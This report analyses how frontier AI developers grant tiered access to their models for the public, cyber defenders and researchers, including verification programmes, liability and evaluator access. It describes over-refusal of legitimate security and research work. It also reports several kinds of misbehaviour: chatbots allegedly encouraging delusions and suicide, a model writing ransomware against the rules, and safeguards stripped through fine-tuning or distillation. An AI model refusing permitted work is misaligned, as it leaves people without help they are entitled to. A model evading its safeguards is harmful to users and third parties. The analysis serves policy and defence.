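Members of the public accept standard terms that the company wrote and, unlike partners, can't negotiate who pays if something goes wrong, so disputes about harm tend to end up in court. The largest group of such cases so far concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits.

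OpenAI responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. This response addresses the allegations about children more than those about delusions or medical advice, which could involve users of any age.

In these cases the victim is often the user, whereas the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos protect third parties from the user. A filter for exploits doesn't help someone whose delusion a chatbot is encouraging. The public class is especially exposed to this harm because it includes children and people in crisis, who would rarely be among a security team's vetted staff. The formula for the value of an access class should therefore also subtract the harm to each user, which could be large even for a model with no dangerous knowledge of hacking or biology.

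The law is unsettled in the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that no federal statute makes developers liable for what their models do. Florida's suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product, and courts have been rejecting the argument that chatbots are protected by Section 230, a 1996 law that gives websites immunity for what their users post. The European Union has gone further with a revised directive that treats AI systems as products and makes developers liable as manufacturers, even without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

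A hosted provider is easy to sue, whichever theory prevails. It has a name and an address, it made claims about its product, it may hold records of the conversation, and a court can order it to change the service.

### Weights that anyone can download

On 13 June, the day after the US order against Fable, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it with almost no conditions.

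| Condition | Fable 5.2 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Anthropic, which can refuse or close an account | Z.AI, once, on the day of release |
| Purpose | What Anthropic's usage policy allows and the classifiers let through | No limits in the licence |
| Witness | Classifiers on every request, and normally 30 days of records | Only whoever runs the copy |
| Liability | Anthropic is an obvious defendant | The licence disclaims liability; the person running a copy may be unknown |
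| Revocation | Anthropic can cut off one user or all of them | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

Anthropic could not release Fable as an open-weight model, because anyone who downloaded it could run it without the classifiers. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training is part of the weights, but users can remove it with further training. The developer could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. This is harder for hacking than for biology, because skill at finding software flaws comes largely from general programming skill, which most buyers want.

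Mistakes are also harder to correct once a developer has published a model's weights, because it can no longer tighten the safeguards on copies that people have downloaded. Anthropic made Fable's filters too strict in June, tightened them further in July and loosened them in three steps by November. If it had found them too weak, it could have tightened them within days.

### How long a restriction is worth keeping

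Withholding a capability from the public prevents misuse only until a free model can do the same thing. Estimates of how long that takes vary. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many tests. In July 2026, Graylin and Rosenwasser placed the leading Chinese models at or near the frontier. Anthropic had given a longer estimate that June, forecasting that many companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but its forecast was not specifically about open weights.

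These figures measure different things, and none measures the lag in the abilities that Fable's classifiers restrict. A model can match another on general tests and still be much worse at writing exploits, as Opus 4.6 was compared with Mythos Preview. The lag can also be longer for harder tasks. Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, but this is little evidence that it could carry out a long attack on a company's network. For hacking, a reasonable working assumption is a lag of 3 to 12 months after the first closed release, with the upper end more likely for the hardest tasks.

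A lag of three months, the lower end of the range, would leave defenders little time. An equally capable free model would arrive at about the time the first 90-day disclosure deadlines expired, and many flaws found in Anthropic's open-source scan have gone longer than that without a known fix. Twelve months would be much more useful. A delay may help less in biology, because developing a vaccine or drug usually takes longer than writing a patch, but the possible harm is so great that even a short delay could be worthwhile.

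Public access can shorten the lag. A rival can distill a hosted model by sending it millions of questions and training on the answers, and Anthropic says it has already identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. Fable's classifiers therefore check for distillation, among other things. A successful attempt could produce a downloadable model with some of Fable's abilities but without its filters.

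A restriction should have a review date, because once a downloadable model can do a task well, blocking that task in Fable mainly inconveniences honest users. Attackers can use the free model instead and leave no records with Anthropic. Some of these blocks should still stay in place for a while. Large models are expensive to run, which keeps some attackers away from them for a time, and the safety margin these blocks provide makes the blocks on more dangerous tasks harder to evade. These reasons justify keeping particular blocks a little longer, but not indefinitely.

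### The case for openness

Open weights make independent scrutiny much easier. A researcher with a copy can examine the model's internal workings, run tests that a host would block, and repeat them years later on exactly the same model. Repeating tests on Fable is difficult even over a few months, because Anthropic changed the classifiers or the model four times between July and November. Fable also launched with a hidden safeguard, which shows why outsiders might want to check for themselves. However, weights alone don't reveal the training data, and a researcher can get deeper access to a closed model, though only with the developer's permission.

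Graylin and Rosenwasser put the most emphasis on competition. When Fable disappeared overnight in June, foreign governments and companies learned that they could lose an American model without warning, a risk they don't face with a downloaded copy. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

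Those numbers probably overstate the change, since the two percentages have different bases and OpenRouter attracts people who are comparing models. Graylin and Rosenwasser also present GLM-5.2 as a response to the June order, but only its timing and marketing can have been, because a developer can't train a large model in a day. Neither objection undermines their general point that each sudden restriction on hosted models gives customers a reason to prefer weights that nobody can withdraw.

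Open weights let poorer countries use a model without a subscription or a foreign company's approval. But Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, argues in a foreword to the university's report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that an open licence does not make a system accessible to those who need it most, because the data, computers and expertise needed to run it are concentrated elsewhere. A health ministry that can't afford $200,000 of chips may get more from a cheap hosted service than from free weights. No AI system has yet been recognised under the international standard for digital public goods, which are open technologies that serve development goals. In another foreword, officials of the Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, warn that requiring every part of a system to be open could invite misuse and work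 against the public interest.

The case for releasing a model's weights depends heavily on timing. If better free models already exist, publishing another adds little danger, and universities, auditors and small companies still benefit from having it. The case against release is strongest for the first downloadable model that can write exploits as well as Mythos. Its developer would end the defenders' head start for everyone, including people who had no say in the decision, and could not reverse the release if defenders had not finished their repairs.

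## Cyber verification programmes: stronger access for checked professionals and companies

Filters that stop the public from using a model to write exploits also block professionals who write them for work. A penetration tester needs much the same help as a criminal would. Project Glasswing served these professionals only if they worked for an organisation that Anthropic had picked. Verification programmes instead let people and companies apply by showing who they are and what security work they do. If the developer approves an applicant, it lifts some of the filters for them.

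OpenAI started its programme in February 2026, and Anthropic followed in April. Google has a third, the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity filters, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. The programme began partly as a way to correct mistakes by safety checks, which restricted some accounts. Owners of those accounts could regain access to the model by joining. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI set the goal that very few users should need to join.

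In April OpenAI added levels of verification to the programme, the highest of which unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview. OpenAI was extending the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a summary of the company's announcement.

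By 7 May, OpenAI had three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with two requests, each shown at two of the three levels. The first asked for a working exploit to demonstrate a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The second asked the model to try that exploit on a live server.

| Level | Who had it | Demonstrate the flaw | Try it on a live server |
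|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Refused, with an offer of safer help | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Answered with working code and instructions | Refused, with an offer to check systems the user owns |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group, initially defenders of critical infrastructure | Not shown | Carried out, with a successful break-in to a test server |

Neither request mentioned who owned the target or whether the owner had agreed to a test, so the difference in how much the model helped at each access level came from what OpenAI had learned about the account holder. OpenAI chose the examples, so they illustrate the policy but do not measure how reliably the models follow it.

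In May, the top access level was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most defenders. That level still blocked malicious activity such as stealing passwords or deploying malware.

### From three levels to Blue and Red

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, named after Daybreak, its range of security products. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, but the model could still refuse requests because of its training. Daybreak Red gave access to models trained specifically for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

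OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how often each model version completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, and the Blue version completed 2.0%. Among the Red models, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Blue gained only half a percentage point on this test, which covers the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red. The result provides little evidence about incident response or malware analysis, the work most Blue users join for. It does show that the model's own training accounts for nearly all the refusals on the most aggressive tasks, so removing the filters would do little for a penetration tester. Completing a request also doesn't guarantee a good answer. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a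 test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities because, according to OpenAI, its reports were shorter.

The next model, GPT-6 Cyber, was a larger step in ability. OpenAI released it on 5 November, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Shao reports that researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* classifies the model as Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on the company's risk scale and one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is classified as High.

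OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks. In late November, Red customers still needed separate approval for it. By default, an organisation using the model through the API must also register the network addresses it will connect from, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

Blue, meanwhile, had become less useful for anyone who wanted the newest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards for everyone without Red, including Blue members.

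### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers and included Mythos in all of them. An independent researcher with a paid personal account can now apply for the kind of model that Anthropic restricted to chosen organisations in April. The tier determines which security work the filters allow, whereas Daybreak Red provides separately trained models.

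The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
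| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

To get Defense Access, applicants must complete an identity check, describe their security work and accept the terms. Individuals need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

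For Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must also show that the company has an established security programme, for example through a current certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme at least a year old. The team must name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that it has certified testers, or provide public evidence of its work or a redacted test report. Specialized applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and list what they can't do at the Red Team tier. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because most operators need defensive help rather than permission to attack.

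The security requirements also rise with the tier. Defense users need multi-factor login and must replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December they will need phishing-resistant login and may no longer use long-lived keys. Red Team organisations must already have phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff. Specialized organisations also need single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Applicants attest to these controls themselves. Anthropic's developer console enforces some of the settings but cannot verify the quality of background checks.

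Anthropic normally retains data from everyone in the programme so that it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as offering models without their filters in exchange for closer monitoring, although some filters remain. Organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos may use the programme without retention for internal work. For now, only organisations with an exemption may join through Amazon's Bedrock service, because Bedrock can't yet support human review of automated warnings.

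Every tier forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approval does not change the biology filters.

If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time in its "sole discretion", and it alone decides whether a violation has occurred.

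### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a penetration-testing company has six employees, has been in business for eighteen months and wants Red Team Access. The steps in this example follow Anthropic's rules.

The firm first needs an Enterprise or API account, because the Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. An administrator applies with the firm's legal name, address and registration number. Most testing firms would show one credential in their own name, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or credit for a recently published vulnerability. This firm has no such credential, so it must instead provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted test report, statement of work or client reference from the past twelve months. It must also attest to the Red Team security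 controls.

A firm that qualifies for Defense Access gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. Once Anthropic approves the firm for Red Team, the firm's administrator sets up a separate workspace and adds people from the team named in the application. They can then use Claude to attack the firm's own network, or to look independently for flaws in software whose makers offer rewards for finding them.

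They cannot yet use it in work for paying clients, which is the firm's whole business. For that, the firm needs to submit a second application, to offer a managed service, in which it explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. This review takes about a week, so even if Anthropic meets both targets, about three weeks pass between the first application and the first client test at the Red Team level.

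During the test, only the firm's staff may prompt Claude. The client receives a report that the staff have reviewed, and never sees the model's raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies these limits on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a specific product such as a patch or an alert. This reasoning is more convincing for a patch than for a penetration-test report, which may explain how to break into a network. But the report goes to the network's owner, who has the best reason to keep it secret.

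The client may still object to data retention. Prompts written during a test can describe flaws the client has not yet fixed, and the exemption from retention covers only internal use. A careful firm would settle this with the client before the test begins.

The client might then ask for a login so that its own engineers can query the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that allow this. The firm could apply to build a tool that does not let the client query the model, but only for defensive work and with data retention on. If the firm gave the client a login anyway, Anthropic could remove the firm from the programme.

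OpenAI has a similar restriction. Under its onboarding guide, ordinary Daybreak access does not cover security services offered to outsiders, so this firm would have to apply to a separate partner programme. In OpenAI's description of managed services, too, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the outcome.

### Know your customer, by law and by contract

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) compares these programmes to banks' know-your-customer duties. A bank must identify each account holder, learn what activity is normal for them, and examine riskier customers more closely. The Cyber Verification Program has rough equivalents in its identity check, automated monitoring for unusual or harmful requests, and extra review for offensive work.

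The legal basis is different. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act and the PATRIOT Act require banks to check customers and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Government examiners inspect the checks, and a bank that neglects them can be fined. Helton slightly overstates this in writing that these laws made banks liable for what malicious customers did with the money. A bank is liable mainly for its own failure to check and report, and it is not normally punished if it did both properly and a customer still deceived it.

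Anthropic and OpenAI run their programmes by contract. They write the rules, decide who has met them and can change them, as both did several times in 2026. The customer promises to stay within the approved uses, and the usual penalty for breaking that promise is loss of access. The US government takes part in reviewing applications, but only for Specialized, Anthropic's smallest tier.

A bank can also see more of the wrongdoing than a model's developer can. Laundered money passes through the bank's own accounts. The developer sees the prompts and answers, but an attack happens on the target company's computers, so the developer may not learn whether anyone used them. Many banks also report to one authority, which can connect their reports. If Anthropic removes a tester for abuse, that tester can apply to OpenAI the next day, and Anthropic has no comparable duty to warn OpenAI.

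Helton asks whether the checks would protect a developer in court if a criminal used its model. Banking law sets out fairly clearly what a bank must do, but verification programmes have no such standard. A court might treat a programme as evidence that the developer took care, or treat a badly run one as evidence that the developer knew of the danger and did too little.

### False refusals and independent researchers

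Helton joined Anthropic's programme after Claude Code, the company's programming tool, wrongly refused one of his requests. He had asked it to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, which tracks changes to software. The filters treated the request as a violation. Anthropic approved him for dual-use work a few days after he applied.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders had the same trouble across the leading models in 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic deliberately made Fable's safety margin wide.

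Verification reduces refusals of permitted work but doesn't eliminate them. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to approved users, failed to complete about 43% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Security researchers complained about persistent refusals, and OpenAI trained the model's successor to refuse far less. Anthropic also warns approved users to expect some blocks on permitted work.

A refusal does the most damage in an emergency. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that when intruders got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its responders could not use frontier models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told the magazine that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. However, it helps only teams that have already joined. Even Anthropic's two-day target is a long time during a break-in, so a company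 that may need the model in an emergency has to apply well before one.

Researchers who work alone can apply only for Defense Access at Anthropic and only for Blue at OpenAI, although OpenAI may grant some of them Red as an exception. Someone who develops exploits alone therefore normally can't use the tiers meant for that work, and gets no reduction in refusals on OpenAI's newest models. A one-person company could apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier if it has been credited in its own name for a recent vulnerability, but without such a credential it would need two certified testers.

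The identity check and physical security key seem a small burden for access to unusual abilities. Excluding individuals from the higher tiers is harder to defend, since a person can be skilled and honest without an employer. An organisation does give the developer some assurance that an individual can't, such as background checks, controlled devices and an officer who answers for the work. An individual's record of responsibly reporting flaws might provide some of the same assurance, and Anthropic already accepts such a record from companies.

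### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

A verified account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, because the thief gains the owner's permissions. Most of the recent security rules address this risk. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to register a physical security key. It removes their approval if they later drop below the required protection, and they need a new identity check and another review to regain it. Someone who has lost every key must use a recovery code and wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice a theft.

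Other rules limit what a thief can do with a stolen API key. Anthropic's keys stop working after seven days, but that is enough time to misuse a new one. OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 Cyber is stricter, because keys work only from approved network addresses. An intruder inside the customer's own network could still use a stolen key.

The checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed the affected individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologised and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. This inconvenienced honest members, and it also means OpenAI had given some people access through a process it no longer trusted.

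An identity check cannot establish what a person will do later. After Anthropic approved Helton, it told him that he was still not allowed to use Claude for work such as ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. He reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some for him anyway. His test, done in April, shows that the software did not always block what the rules prohibited at that time. A single test cannot show how common such failures are, and Anthropic has since rebuilt the programme.

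OpenAI monitors the use of its cyber models to catch misuse that vetting misses. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend an organisation's API access to these models. If the organisation has given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user whose activity was flagged, after warnings and human review. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate research. A customer who thinks a suspension is wrong can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

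As with Glasswing's partners, prompts alone may not reveal misuse. An authorised test differs from a crime because the system's owner has permitted it, usually in a contract that the AI developer has never seen. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that each test was approved in advance, but it does not list this confirmation among the evidence for testing firms, which test other people's systems. A firm that tested without permission would still be breaking the rules, because the tier covers only authorised tests. That rule would be much easier to enforce if Anthropic asked for the client's signed authorisation in a random sample of cases.

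Customers have to provide some of the control themselves. Goller argues that the real enforcement happens in the user's own infrastructure, which can limit what an AI agent sees and accesses. OpenAI advises customers to run the models in isolated environments and to specify which systems the models may access. These measures protect well against a careless tester or a model that exceeds its instructions, but a dishonest customer can leave them out.

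There is little public data on how often verified users abuse their access. In the invented example from the opening section, a classifier made the public class break even by cutting the harm of each misuse from $500 million to $200 million. Lifting the classifier for a verified user would return the harm of each misuse to $500 million, so the chance of undetected misuse would have to fall by 60% to keep the expected harm per user the same. Careful vetting may well achieve that for an established company with a named team. It is less certain for individuals, because anyone planning an attack has a strong reason to apply, and photo ID only shows who they are.

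### Who picks the winners

In June, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described selective access to models as a new source of power. Security companies had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also competed for access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios noted that selective access also let both developers make money from abilities they considered too dangerous to sell openly.

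OpenAI replies that identity checks with objective criteria avoid arbitrary gatekeeping. It also says no purchase or contract guarantees access to Daybreak. Published criteria are a clear improvement on the way Anthropic picked Glasswing's partners, because a testing firm can now read what evidence it needs and apply again if it fails.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep considerable discretion over whom they approve. Anthropic warns that the listed evidence does not guarantee approval. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This test favours companies with many customers and is hard to apply consistently. If an individual fails identity verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the result or explain the checks behind it.

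The developers also compete with some of the companies they vet. OpenAI sells Daybreak and Anthropic sells Claude Security, so a firm that wants to build a scanning product on their strongest models needs permission from a potential rival. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. Nothing in the public rules suggests that either company has refused a competitor for commercial reasons, but an independent appeals process would make such a refusal easier to detect.

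Both companies have tried to reach defenders who can't pay or don't qualify. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for those who protect essential services. In October Anthropic (2026) announced that it would regularly scan open-source projects for free and provide engineers and models to defenders of critical infrastructure. These offers address the complaint about cost better than the complaint about power, because the developers still choose whom to help.

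OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the same head-start argument as Anthropic did for Glasswing. But OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* concedes that too many defenders still lack the models that could help them. The partners it names include Accenture, IBM and the large accounting firms. These companies can reach thousands of clients, but they are not the ones that most need a head start.

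Competition limits each developer's power. A firm that Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI or Google, and a developer that refuses too many honest applicants will lose their business. Dishonest applicants also benefit from this choice, because they need to deceive only one of the three.

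## Access for research: outside evaluators, academics and biologists

Researchers want access to AI models for two reasons. Some evaluate the model itself, to learn what it can do and whether its safeguards hold, and they may need to switch off those safeguards, retrain the model or look inside it. Others, such as biologists, use the model as a tool, for example to design a protein or search the literature. They need a strong model that will answer questions about biology, and seldom care how it works.

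### How deeply an evaluator can look

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. With ordinary access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, as any customer can. If the model refuses, the evaluator learns that the safeguards caught that wording, but not whether the model could answer without them or whether another wording would get through.

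If the developer switches off the classifiers and supplies a version without refusal training, the evaluator can see what the model will produce without these safeguards. Comparing this with the public version shows how much the safeguards block. A poor answer is still hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or may have it and fail to use it.

Fine-tuning helps evaluators find out whether a model has knowledge that its answers don't show. The evaluator trains the model a little further, perhaps on harmless laboratory protocols. If its answers then improve sharply, the model probably had most of the knowledge already. The result also indicates what a thief could get from stolen weights.

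Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it works on a request. An evaluator who reads them may find signs that the model recognised the request as a test, which could explain a suspiciously bad answer. An evaluator who has the weights can do all of this without the developer's help, and can also change any part of the model.

A single good answer proves that a model can do something dangerous, so even shallow access can reveal a danger. Ruling out a danger takes much deeper access, because the evaluator has to exclude every explanation for the model's failures other than a lack of ability. But the deepest access isn't right for every test, since someone who wants to know whether Fable's classifiers work has to test Fable with the classifiers on.

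*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) groups these depths of access into three levels. The report comes from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Black-box access covers queries and basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as selected activations, and may allow fine-tuning. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's own findings.

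Developers and evaluators have not agreed on which level of access is enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to model internals and versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that the meaning of "sufficient" remains ambiguous.

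According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, Anthropic gave outside parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to check for several risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's unredacted risk assessment and 110 pages of additional material. It also reports that the safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's benchmark. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Even if SecureBio's review covered this model, reading documents and counting refusals does not show what the model can do once someone gets past the safeguards.

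### The Access–Risk Matrix

Deeper access also gives an attacker more to steal or alter. The RUSI taskforce's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each of eight kinds of access, from sending queries to accessing the servers a model runs on, contributes to seven security risks and one possible outcome, the use of the model as a weapon. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. Medium means the access helps considerably but isn't the main route, and low means it contributes only indirectly.

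Hurel and colleagues developed the matrix through three online workshops between October and December 2025, and consulted 39 experts in all, including staff of AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. They also drew on published research and known incidents. Google supported the project, which covers only closed models and leaves out government evaluators. The ratings are expert judgements, and the report calls them indicative. This is part of the matrix:

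| Access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The cell for reading the internals and model theft is rated high. An evaluator might ask to read a model's internals to find out whether it can tell a test from real use. The internals include the weights, and anyone who copies the weights has stolen the model. Without the weights, a thief would have to train an imitation on the model's answers, which is the medium risk in the row above.

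The developer could then choose from the report's list of controls against theft. It could keep the weights in a secure enclave, protected hardware that lets approved programs use the weights without exporting them. It could also log each session, screen the evaluator's staff and require them by contract to destroy the data afterwards.

However, the rating is too coarse for this request because it covers both grey-box access to selected activations and white-box access to all the weights. This evaluator needs only activations, and a selection of them would not by itself yield a working copy of the model. If the developer computed the activations on its own servers and shared only those, the evaluator could still do the test with a far lower risk of theft.

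A developer can choose which researchers first receive a full copy of a model, but that doesn't stop the copy from spreading. In February 2023 Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The matrix also leaves out the value of the research. Every kind of access has at least one medium or high rating, so a developer that looked only at the ratings could find a reason to refuse any request. Hurel and colleagues argue for matching the protections to each evaluation instead of restricting access across the board.

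### The gap between outsiders and company staff

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from late June 2026, argues that outside safety researchers will fall further behind company staff. It lists five causes, starting with the most serious: companies may never release their best models; release them late; add safeguards that don't apply to staff; charge too much or limit use; or prevent outsiders from fine-tuning them.

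The essay is mainly about researchers who use models to speed up their work. It estimates that public models will trail internal ones by three to six months, and argues that the same delay will leave outsiders further behind as progress accelerates. In a forecast from the AI Futures model, company staff at first develop software 2.8 times as fast with AI as without it, while outsiders whose models are three months behind work about twice as fast. Eight months later the figures are 84 and nine, so the insiders' advantage has grown from a factor of 1.4 to more than nine. The author thinks these numbers overstate the gap, because outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software development.

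When the essay appeared, a US government order was keeping Fable 5 offline. Anthropic restored it on 1 July, so the fear that models of this class would stay unreleased did not come true that summer. The author also expected safeguards to matter little, but replies to the essay cast doubt on that. A researcher who works on controlling AI systems called cybersecurity safeguards a huge recent problem, even on Opus 4.8. Another researcher, at the research group Forethought, reported that Fable blocked strategy work that involved only reviewing documents and thinking problems through.

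Blocks on AI research are a particular problem for evaluators because they may stop tests of how well a model can do that research. At the time of the discussion, Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden aims, did not have access to Fable without these blocks. OpenAI did give METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, access to GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for an evaluation before release. One participant could not recall any verification programme for AI research like those for cybersecurity. The reductions in blocking that Anthropic has since reported are in cybersecurity and biology.

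Cost is easier to solve. The essay suggests that donors could pay for the computing if companies sold access without a markup. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year. But researchers with funding still need permission to use restricted models. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives researchers free credits but excludes models that are not public.

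According to the essay, limits on fine-tuning should do little harm, since a model that works well for a company's engineers should also work well for others. This may be right for people who use models, but one reply objects that fine-tuning and access to internals matter much more to people who study them.

Developers have serious reasons to refuse outsiders access. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, a large collection of answers can help a rival train a competing model, and each outside account adds a login that attackers could steal. An evaluator known to have special access may also attract spies. The commenter who stressed fine-tuning and internals argues that companies will increasingly have to protect their models from their own employees' accounts, and that the same protections would make outside access safer. If there were one outsider with access for every five employees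 with it, the added risk could be small.

That estimate assumes outsiders protect their accounts about as well as the company does. A small non-profit may not, and the reported leak of Mythos Preview came through an outside vendor. Keeping the model on the developer's servers removes much of this problem, because evaluators can fine-tune it or read its activations without holding the weights.

### Biologists

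Biologists rarely need any of this. Their problem is that Fable still passes much of their work to a weaker model. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic's help pages advise against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology or drug development. This could be a considerable loss, because in Anthropic's own tests Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bound to their targets ten times as strongly as the best entries in competitions run by the company Adaptyv Bio.

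Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives advanced researchers access with reduced biology safeguards. In early September the program was an invitation-only trial, and IntuitionLabs noted that Anthropic had described the vetting only in general terms. By November, biomedical organisations could apply for Mythos. Approval relaxes the safeguards but doesn't remove them all, since Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers for the same categories of request as Fable.

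OpenAI has published much more about its programme for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) opened it to qualified US companies in April, and in September OpenAI extended it to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers:

| | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
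|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Everyday science, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments | Frontier biological research |
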